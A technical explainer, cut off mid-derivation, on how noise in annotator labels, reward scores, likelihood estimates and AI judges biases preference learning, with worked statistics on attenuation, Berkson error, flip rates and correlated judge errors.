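# How measurement noise in rewards, likelihoods and annotator judgments distorts learned preferences, and how to correct it

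## What preference learning estimates and what measurement error does to estimates

Preference learning trains AI systems on judgments about which of two outputs is better. A developer gives a language model a prompt, collects two responses, and asks a person or another model to pick the better one. The developer then uses a large set of these picks to guide further training. Developers like comparisons because they are often easier for people to provide than expert demonstrations.

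Preference data contain only an imperfect measurement of a response's quality. Annotators misread responses and get tired, scoring models give inaccurate scores, and some models can only estimate the likelihoods that training uses. Statisticians call this measurement error and have studied it for more than a century. They found that random errors often bias an estimate in a predictable direction instead of canceling out, and that collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce this bias.

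### From comparisons to a trained policy

The model under training is a *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Preferences enter through a *reward* $r(x,y)$, a number that stands for how good the response is. Most methods connect the two with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

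$$\Pr(\text{first response preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses and $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+\exp(-d))$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Annotators who follow this model pick the lower-reward response 27% of the time when the difference is 1, so some disagreement is part of the model and no error at all. Recording mistakes come on top of that.

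A *reward model* is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the recorded pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. What does this fit estimate? Suppose annotators compare the same two responses many times and the first one wins a share $p$ of the comparisons. Writing $d$ for the fitted reward difference, the average loss is $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d))$, and it reaches its minimum where $\sigma(d) = p$, that is, where $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A response that wins 88% of the time ends up with a reward advantage of 2. So the fit recovers the log-odds of the *recorded* preference, and anything that shifts the recorded frequencies shifts the reward with them.

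Preference learning depends only on the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. An error that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount therefore does no harm. Changing the scale of the rewards, however, does affect both.

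With a reward in hand, developers look for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, and the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses, which measures how far the policy has moved. The KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A larger $\beta$ means weaker optimization.

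The problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimize then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the starting policy, reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\beta$.

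If the starting policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1 with $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 to 1 with $\beta = 0.1$. Both values are realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarization and 0.1 elsewhere. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.1 in the reward difference multiplies the odds between the two responses by 2.7.

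If every reward difference is estimated at half its true size, the exponent in the formula also halves, exactly as if the developer had doubled $\beta$. The policy stays too close to its starting point, but the reweighting still favors the right responses, and a developer who knows the factor can compensate by lowering $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ cannot correct errors that shrink some differences and stretch others.

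Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of the policy formula and solved it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. In the Bradley–Terry model the two $Z(x)$ terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. Write $h(y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-likelihood ratio of a response under the policy in training. The loss for a pair becomes

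$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big).$$

A scaled log-likelihood ratio replaces the reward, so the developer can minimize the loss directly over the policy's parameters, without reinforcement learning. The method still fits a Bradley–Terry model to the recorded preferences. Each pair moves the policy by an amount proportional to $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. This weight is largest for pairs that the current policy ranks opposite to the label, including those that an annotator mislabeled. The loss also requires computing $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, but for some models the developer can only estimate a substitute, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), by random sampling.

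Another widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses rewards for individual responses. These rewards come from a reward model or from a verifier, which is a program or model that marks a response right or wrong. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, normalizes their rewards within the group, and makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

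### Noise in a straight-line regression

The theory of measurement error starts with a linear model, $Y = a + bX + \eta$, where $Y$ is an outcome, $X$ is a quantity it depends on, and $\eta$ is unrelated noise. In place of $X$, the analyst observes $W = X + U$, where the error $U$ has mean zero and variance $v$ and is independent of $X$ and $\eta$. Statisticians call this *classical error*. In a preference pipeline, $Y$ might be a quality rating, $X$ the factual accuracy of a response, and $W$ an automated grader's estimate of that accuracy.

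Least squares computes the slope as the covariance of $W$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $W$. The noise has no relation to the outcome, so the covariance is the same as without noise, $b\,\mathrm{var}(X)$. The variance of $W$, on the other hand, is $\mathrm{var}(X) + v$. With enough data the fitted slope therefore settles at

$$b \cdot \frac{\mathrm{var}(X)}{\mathrm{var}(X) + v} = \lambda b.$$

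The factor $\lambda$ is the *reliability ratio*, the share of the measurement's variance that comes from the true quantity. Since it lies between zero and one, the estimate shrinks towards zero, which is called *attenuation*. When signal and noise have equal variance, $\lambda = 0.5$ and the estimated effect is half the true one. Smaller noise causes much less shrinkage. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025) gives a factor of 0.99 when the noise has a tenth of the signal's standard deviation and 0.90 when it has a third. Geometrically, the noise spreads the points horizontally but not vertically, so the best-fitting line is flatter.

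McGill University's course notes *Highlights / Key Concepts in NKNW4 Chapter 4* (1999) work through an example in which the error variance nearly equals the true variance. The example relates the ages of 40 students in 1986 to their ages thirteen years later. The true slope is 1, since every student ages by the same amount. Randomly moving each 1986 age up or down by five years adds an error variance of 25 to a true variance of 24.4, and the fitted slope drops to 0.51. The fitted line predicts that a student recorded as 17 in 1986 ages 20 years by 1999, while a student recorded as 47 ages about five.

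The flat line is the right one to use for guessing a student's 1999 age from an equally unreliable record, because someone recorded as 47 is probably younger than that. But an analyst would be wrong to read 0.51 as the effect of *true* age, or to apply the line to records with a different amount of noise.

Charles Spearman described attenuation in correlations in 1904 and showed how to correct it when the reliability is known. Udny Yule's early textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* warned that increasing the number of observations does not remove the discrepancy. In the derivation above, $\lambda$ does not depend on sample size, so a larger sample brings the estimate closer to $\lambda b$ and narrows the confidence interval around that wrong value. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, list the belief that large samples compensate for measurement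 error as the first of five myths in epidemiology. They note that more data can make up for lost precision, but that at low reliability this alone may take 50 times as many observations or more.

The same two kinds of error appear in reward learning. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers settings in which the learner has to reconstruct part of the situation it is judging. In one experiment, the preference labels came from a clean Bradley–Terry model, but the reward was fitted to perturbed versions of the features behind those labels. More comparisons reduced the statistical error but not the error caused by the perturbed features.

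A more flexible model does not help either. Ting trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters on 1,000 noisy points from the line $y = 2x$. With equal signal and noise, the network compressed its predictions to about half the true range, just as linear regression did, and penalizing large weights did not change this. On a cubic curve, with noise half as large as the signal, the network compressed its predictions to about 0.65 of the true range, where the straight-line formula gives 0.8.

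Noise in the outcome, by contrast, does not bias the estimated slope. Suppose the analyst measures $X$ exactly but records $Y$ plus an error that is independent of $X$. The error changes neither the outcome's covariance with $X$ nor the variance of $X$, so the estimated slope is still $b$ on average. The error does add to the scatter $\eta$ around the line, which widens the confidence interval. Averaging $k$ independent measurements of the same outcome divides the error's variance by $k$.

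That guarantee depends on the error being independent. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025), which compares survey answers with administrative records, points out that non-classical error in the outcome biases a linear fit. If raters give long responses too much credit, for example, the estimated effect of length will be too high. The guarantee also doesn't cover preference labels, because an error in a yes-or-no label can only flip it, and that is not independent additive noise.

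With several predictors, even the direction of the bias is hard to predict. According to *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025), error in one predictor typically biases the slopes of all the others too, unless the mismeasured predictor is uncorrelated with them. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe a large simulation in which the outcome depended on one variable but not on a second, correlated variable. In one case, both measurements had a reliability of 0.90, the true values had a correlation of 0.90, and the first variable explained a quarter of the outcome's variance. A test for an effect of the second variable should have given false positives 5% of the time, but the rate was 9% in data sets with 50 observations and rose to 74% in those with 1,000.

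When a regression uses two correlated variables and only the first is measured with noise, it underestimates the first variable's effect and attributes part of that effect to the second. Something similar could happen to a reward model that receives a noisy measure of accuracy and an exact word count. If accurate responses also tend to be longer, the model will attribute part of accuracy's effect to length.

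### Berkson error

In *Berkson error*, the true value $X$ varies around the recorded value $W$, so $X = W + U$, with $U$ independent of $W$. For example, if someone sets a thermostat to 22 degrees and records 22, the room's actual temperature varies around that figure. The same error arises when researchers assign every worker in an occupation that occupation's average exposure, and it would arise if a developer assigned every response from a model that model's average quality.

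In a 1950 article, "Are There Two Regressions?", Joseph Berkson showed that error in a variable which the experimenter sets does not bias the fitted line. Substituting into the straight-line model gives

$$Y = a + b(W + U) + \eta = a + bW + (bU + \eta).$$

The term in brackets is independent of $W$, so the error behaves like noise in the outcome and the slope remains $b$, however large $v$ is.

Both results follow from one expression. As long as the measurement is unrelated to $\eta$, the fitted slope settles at

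$$b \cdot \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,W)}{\mathrm{var}(W)}.$$

The covariance equals $\mathrm{var}(X)$ under classical error, which makes the factor $\lambda$, and $\mathrm{var}(W)$ under Berkson error, which makes the factor 1. The factor can also exceed 1. If a rater uses only the middle of the scale and records exactly half of every true difference, the covariance is half of $\mathrm{var}(X)$, the variance of the record is a quarter of $\mathrm{var}(X)$, and the estimated slope is twice the true slope.

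An analyst can also produce Berkson error on purpose, by replacing each noisy measurement with the expected true value given that measurement. This correction is called regression calibration, and *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) explains that it works because the remaining error is Berkson error.

### Curved functions and the Jensen gap

Berkson's result requires a linear relationship, and few relationships in preference learning are linear. The policy formula has an exponential, the Bradley–Terry model has a logistic curve, and its loss has a logarithm. Passing a noisy quantity through a curved function shifts the average of the output even when the noise averages zero.

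Suppose a quantity's true value is 0, but its measurement is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The exponential of the true value is $\exp(0) = 1$, while the exponential of the measurement is 2.72 half the time and 0.37 the other half, an average of 1.54. The excess of 0.54 is the *Jensen gap*, the difference between the average of a function of a noisy quantity and the function of its average.

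A second-order approximation gives the gap for any smooth function $f$. Near the mean $m$,

$$f(m+U) \approx f(m) + f'(m)\,U + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(m)\,U^2.$$

When we average, the middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero, and $U^2$ becomes $v$. So the gap is about $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(m)\,v$, half the curvature times the noise variance. It is positive where the function bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. The table applies the same noise of $\pm 1$ (so $v = 1$) to the three functions that matter most here.

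| Function | Value without noise | Average with noise | Jensen gap | Half the curvature times $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weight, $\exp(m)$ at $m=0$ | 1.000 | 1.543 | +0.543 | +0.500 |
| Bradley–Terry probability, $\sigma(m)$ at $m=2$ | 0.881 | 0.842 | −0.039 | −0.040 |
| Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$ at $m=0$ | 0.693 | 0.813 | +0.120 | +0.125 |

The approximation is good for small noise and gets worse as the noise grows. For the exponential with noise of $\pm 2$, the true gap is 2.76, but the formula gives 2.

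Berkson error is no longer harmless here. Suppose the recorded value is $w$ and the true value is $w+1$ or $w-1$ with equal probability. If the outcome is the exponential of the true value, its average at each recorded $w$ is $1.54\exp(w)$. A curve fitted to the recorded values is then 54% steeper than the true one everywhere, so the bias is *away* from zero.

Under a Bradley–Terry model, the same error instead shrinks the estimated reward difference. At a recorded difference of 2, the first response wins 84% of comparisons instead of 88%, so the fitted difference is 1.67. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) states that logistic regression, the family to which Bradley–Terry belongs, is only approximately consistent under Berkson error. The distortion can be greater when the shape of the curve is unknown. In an application in *Regressions with Berkson errors in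 covariates* (2013), ignoring the error considerably changed the shape of the estimated response.

The standard reference is the textbook *Measurement Error in Nonlinear Models*, which Raymond Carroll, David Ruppert and Leonard Stefanski published in 1995 and expanded with Ciprian Crainiceanu in 2006. Noise does not always bias effects towards zero, though applied researchers still tend to assume it does. Van Smeden and colleagues count this assumption as another myth, and point out that it fails when the error depends on the outcome, when the error is in a variable the analyst is controlling for, and sometimes when a noisy predictor has more than two categories. For example, *Impact of exposure measurement error in air pollution epidemiology* compared two types of error in pollution measurements, and one of them increased the estimated health risk per unit of pollution.

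## Finding where the noise enters and measuring it

Classical error shrinks a slope but Berkson error does not, so correcting a preference pipeline requires knowing what kind of noise it contains as well as how much. Noise can enter at five places. An annotator may misread a response or click the wrong button. The reward model may receive incomplete or inaccurate information, such as a truncated conversation or a poor factuality score from another tool. Training may rely on a random estimate of a likelihood. A verifier or AI judge may give the wrong reward. Finally, the finished reward model has errors because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels.

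### Three questions to ask at each place

Noise in a score can be fresh or fixed. Fresh noise takes a new value each time the pipeline scores a response. For example, an AI judge that samples its answers may approve an essay on one run and reject it on the next. A fixed error is the same every time, as when a checker that compares text strings rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Averaging repeated scores reduces fresh noise but not fixed errors.

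Noise that varies from one measurement to the next can become fixed once it is recorded. An annotator who clicks the wrong button would probably label the same pair correctly next time. But once the wrong label is in the dataset, every pass over the data uses it, and a reward model fitted to the data repeats whatever it learned from that label.

An average error rate can hide large differences in noise between responses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes one verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

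Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error random if, once we know whether the response is correct, nothing else about the prompt or response helps to predict it. They call it systematic if it depends on something like format or a keyword, which a policy can learn to produce. A fixed error need not be systematic, since a wrong click stays in the dataset but no property of the response predicts it.

The table gives the usual answers, though a particular pipeline may differ.

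| Place | Fresh or fixed? | Does the size vary between responses? | Does it depend on properties of the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's label | Fresh during labeling, fixed once recorded | Yes, close or difficult pairs produce more disagreement | Often, for example on length or wording |
| Information the reward model sees | Fixed if computed once, fresh if sampled again for each use | Yes, if some responses are harder to summarize or check | Often, for example on language or format |
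| Likelihood estimate | Fresh, apart from the fixed gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood | Usually, since longer responses add up more random terms | Its size does, through length |
| Reward or verdict | Fixed for a rule-based checker, partly fresh for a judge that samples | Yes, hard problems produce more errors | Often, for example on format or keywords |
| Finished reward model | Fixed | Yes, errors are larger on unfamiliar responses | Usually |

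### Asking the same person twice

The simplest way to measure annotator noise is to show someone the same pair again. Suppose that one response really is better and that the annotator picks the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate. If the two labels err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

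Solving for the flip rate gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

For 75% agreement the square root is 0.707, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.15. Agreement of 90% gives 0.05, and 60% gives 0.28. The equation has a second solution, 0.85 in the first case, which we can rule out if annotators do better than chance.

Political scientists use this formula for conjoint surveys, in which respondents choose between two profiles, such as two candidates, with randomly assigned attributes. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating the first choice at the end of the survey, usually about five choices later, with the left and right profiles swapped. They reran eight published studies this way. Respondents picked the same profile again 77% of the time on average, ranging from 73.0% to 80.7% across studies. These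 rates correspond to flip rates of 0.11 to 0.16.

The method assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's preference. If respondents remembered their first answer and repeated it, the measured flip rate would be too low. Memory does not seem to have been a problem, since none of the 9,472 respondents in the project's surveys reported noticing the repetition.

Clayton and colleagues also tested whether some choices are noisier than others. They measured agreement for 48 combinations of profiles in two samples, and the correlation between the samples was only 0.23. When they compared agreement by type of respondent instead, the correlation was 0.85. So reliability depended on who was answering and hardly at all on which profiles they saw.

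That may not hold for AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called it "much better", but in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". Overall agreement was 68.0%, which would give a flip rate of 0.20. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error on overall agreement is about 11 percentage points either way, so the flip rate could be from 0.12 to 0.31.

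When flip rates differ between pairs, the formula underestimates their average. Suppose annotators always get half of the pairs right and guess on the other half. Agreement is then 100% on the first half and 50% on the second, or 75% overall. The formula gives a flip rate of 0.15, but the true average is 0.25.

### Near-ties

The formula also assumes that a correct answer exists, but under the Bradley–Terry model, labels can disagree without either being an error. If the reward difference is 1.76, the better response wins 85% of the time and two labels agree 75% of the time, with no errors to correct. A flip rate of 0.15 produces the same percentages.

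In their supplementary appendix, Clayton and colleagues explain that researchers should not apply the correction if people's choices follow a random-utility model, in which the value a person places on each option varies randomly, and contain no other errors. They reject that model for typical conjoint surveys, partly because experiments have found that people's choices violate its assumptions. The model is harder to reject in preference learning, because Bradley–Terry is itself a random-utility model.

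Repeating some pairs in which one response is obviously better helps separate random flips from near-ties as causes of disagreement. With a reward difference of 5, Bradley–Terry predicts 99% agreement. If annotators also flip 15% of their answers at random, agreement falls to near 75%. Disagreement on obvious pairs can therefore be used to estimate the flip rate, and any additional disagreement on other pairs probably comes from near-ties. The estimate will be too low if annotators pay less attention to harder pairs.

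### Asking different people

In most preference datasets, no annotator labels the same comparison twice, so developers usually report agreement between people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Applying the formula gives a flip rate of 0.17.

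If the disagreement is random error, a model trained on these labels could exceed 71.4% accuracy, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit. With a flip rate of 0.17, a model that always picked the better report would match an individual expert's label 83% of the time.

Disagreement between people may also reflect different values or different readings of the question. The experts agreed more on law than on the arts, which fits that explanation, although the arts reports may also be closer in quality. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the formula would count their disagreement as noise even if each applies that reading consistently.

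Comparing how well annotators agree with themselves and with each other helps to tell these cases apart. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their second rating was always within one point of the first. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance). These are similarity ratings, and "within one point" is lenient on a five-point scale, but the annotators seem to have judged differently from each other while each staying fairly consistent.

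### Whether annotators have a preference to report

All of these estimates assume that annotators have preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't, especially on questions about values. They start from survey research by Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion to report. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot, so wording and context influence it.

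Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behavior in two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which they score how harmful a prompt is. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to the annotator having no preference, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

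PluriHarms compared harm ratings for prompts that make the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

They also report that the noise biases ratings in one direction. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and excluding the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, averaging over more annotators will not remove the noise.

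The evidence for a direction is weaker than the examples of unstable ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's ratings across *different* prompts on one theme by the variance across random sets of that person's prompts. By this measure, someone who carefully rates mild requests differently from serious ones within a theme would also count as inconsistent. In the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, but 11 also changed when only the less consistent half did.

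It is also unclear how common the problem is. The 44 cases come from a search for inconsistent ratings, so they cannot give a base rate. The researchers also acknowledge that they classified the cases by their own judgment. In the main text, 20% of 683 closely matching PRISM pairs are inconsistent, but in a robustness check in the appendix, the figure is 55% of about 44,000 pairs. In more than half of the inconsistent pairs among the 683, the annotator was scoring different responses to the same prompt, which may well deserve different scores.

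Someone can use a 100-point scale erratically but still reliably pick the better of two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that a person who picks a response in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning.

Averages can be stable even when individual judgments are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, randomly split its human judgments in half and estimated overall preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.97 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This test would not detect a wording effect that influences everyone the same way, because both halves would contain it.

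Ghafouri and colleagues show that unstable ratings occur in real training data, but not how much they affect pairwise labels. To find out, they suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, which adds little work. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that is too few to estimate an individual's flip rate reliably. With 20 repeats and 75% agreement, the margin of error is ±19 percentage points. Pooling repeats from many annotators gives a usable average.

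### Judges that make the same mistakes

Rerunning an AI judge measures only the noise that changes between runs. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 when one model labeled the same 1,000 samples twice, but 0.80 between two different models. A developer who only reran the first model would have concluded that its labels contained almost no noise.

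Using several models reveals more, but they may share errors. According to *TaP* (2025), AI annotators agreed with each other on more than 90% of preference pairs, compared with nearly 80% for human annotators. If errors were independent, those figures would mean flip rates of about 0.05 for the models and 0.11 for the people. If the errors of two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, however, agreement becomes

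$$A = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho).$$

With a correlation of 0.44, 90% agreement means a flip rate of 0.10, twice the first estimate.

That correlation is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes, a result that Gupta and Joshi's survey also mentions. Kohli gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The models classified how two statements relate or chose the more plausible explanation, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

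To turn this into a number of votes, take $k$ judges whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$. Averaging their votes reduces the variance only as much as averaging

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes would. For nine judges, this is $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

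All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority views, because a majority of 100 people is not always right. But Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, and found a correlation of 0.44 and 1.99 effective votes. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer current.

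Newer models are more accurate but share even more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5. However, the majority vote of the three frontier judges was right on 93% of the pairs, against 60% for the ten weaker judges, so the number of effective votes does not measure accuracy.

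Wrong labels in a benchmark can inflate these correlations, because all the judges that answer a mislabeled pair correctly appear to make the same mistake. Suppose three judges each err independently on 5% of pairs, and 3% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. The measured error correlation would be 0.33 even though the true one is zero. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels barely changed the correlation among their ten open-weight judges. But those judges are wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so label errors matter much less for them than for judges that are right more than 90% of the time.

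### Re-checking a sample

Repeated measurements can share errors, so a developer also needs some answers from a more trustworthy source. For a verifier, this means having experts re-check a random sample of its verdicts to estimate its false-positive rate (the share of incorrect responses it accepts) and its false-negative rate (the share of correct responses it rejects).

A verifier's false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects, which is easy to confuse with the share of its rejections that are mistaken. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, which gives the second share. Calculating the false-negative rate also requires the number of correct responses the verifier accepted.

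Suppose a verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 responses, and re-checking a sample suggests that 5% of the accepted responses are incorrect and 20% of the rejected ones are correct. The accepted responses then include 570 correct and 30 incorrect ones, and the rejected responses include 80 correct and 320 incorrect ones. The verifier rejects 80 of the 650 correct responses, a false-negative rate of 12%, and accepts 30 of the 350 incorrect ones, a false-positive rate of 9%.

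Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If the 5% came from finding ten wrong answers among 200 accepted responses, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 9%, and the false-positive rate from 5% to 14%.

The rates also go out of date as the policy changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of incorrect answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. Developers should therefore keep re-checking responses from the current policy during training.

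The same approach works for a reward model's inputs. If a tool scores factual accuracy, experts can score a few hundred of the same responses, and the variance of the differences between the tool's scores and the experts' estimates the noise variance $v$. Without experts, the developer can use two tools whose errors are independent and equally large. The difference between their scores has variance $2v$, so half of that variance estimates $v$. If the tools share errors, this estimate is too low.

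Developers can check a finished reward model by comparing its choices with trusted labels on new pairs. They can also train several copies from different random starting points to see how much the scores vary, but this can miss errors the copies share because they all learn from the same mislabeled pairs.

### Redrawing a likelihood estimate

A developer can measure the noise in a likelihood estimate without annotators by drawing the estimate repeatedly. Suppose five independent ELBO estimates for one response are −210, −206, −214, −208 and −212. Their mean is −210, and the squared deviations from it sum to 40. Dividing by four, one less than the number of draws, gives a variance of 10 for a single estimate. The average of all five has a variance of $10/5 = 2$.

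Five draws give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the estimates are normally distributed, the standard error of the sample variance is about 70% of the true variance. Pooling the sample variances across responses of similar length gives a more precise estimate, while pooling them across all responses would hide differences in noise between short and long ones.

DPO's loss combines four log-likelihood estimates, because it uses two responses and evaluates each under both the policy and the reference model. If the four estimates use independent random draws, their variances add. If they share draws, some of the error may cancel, so it is safer to recompute the whole combination several times and measure its variance directly. But repeating the calculation doesn't show how far the ELBO lies below the true log-likelihood, because that gap is the same in every draw.

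## Randomly wrong annotator labels

Suppose we repeat questions to annotators and find a flip rate of 0.2, meaning one in five recorded preferences is the reverse of the correct one. If every pair is equally likely to be flipped, we can work out the effect on the reward model with simple algebra.

### A constant flip rate

Let $p$ be the probability that annotators prefer the first response before any flips, and $q$ the probability that the dataset shows them preferring it. The first response wins in the dataset if it really won and the label stayed as it was, or if it lost and the label flipped:

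$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

If each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a true preference of 90% is recorded as 74%. The Bradley–Terry fit recovers the log-odds of the recorded preference, so the learned reward difference is 1.05 instead of 2.20.

| True preference | True reward difference | Recorded preference | Fitted reward difference | Share that remains |
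|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 | 56% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 29% |

The better response still wins most of its recorded comparisons as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. Small differences are multiplied by about $1-2\varepsilon$, which is 0.6 here, and large ones shrink proportionally much more. No fitted difference can exceed $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 here, because even a response that everyone prefers loses 20% of its recorded comparisons.

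The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ also appears in economists' models of yes-or-no outcomes. According to *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, if the errors are unrelated to the variables in the model, a variable's effect on the recorded outcome differs from its true effect in proportion to the sum of the two misclassification probabilities. When both probabilities are $\varepsilon$, the sum is $2\varepsilon$, so the effect on the recorded outcome is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the true effect.

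The order is only sure to be preserved between responses that annotators compared directly. Suppose annotators compare response X with Z, and X is better by 4. Response Y is better than Z by 3.8, but annotators only compare Y with W and W with Z, and each of those differences is 1.9. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the difference of 4 shrinks to 1.32 and the two smaller ones shrink to 0.95 each. The smaller ones add up to put Y ahead of Z by 1.91, so Y now ranks above X. Reward models compare most responses indirectly, by generalizing from other pairs, so a constant flip rate could cause some reversals in practice. Flip rates that differ between comparisons can reverse rankings more directly.

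### Noise in the perceived reward difference

An annotator may also misjudge how much better one response is than another. Suppose the true reward difference is $d$, but the annotator perceives $d + U$ and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, where $U$ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $v$. The probability that the annotator chooses the first response is then the average of $\sigma(d+U)$ over $U$.

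This average has no simple exact formula, but the logistic curve is close to the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$. Matching their slopes at zero gives $\sigma(x) \approx \Phi(cx)$ with $c^2 = \pi/8$. For the normal curve, the average is exactly $\Phi\big(cd/\sqrt{1+c^2v}\big)$. Converting back to the logistic curve gives

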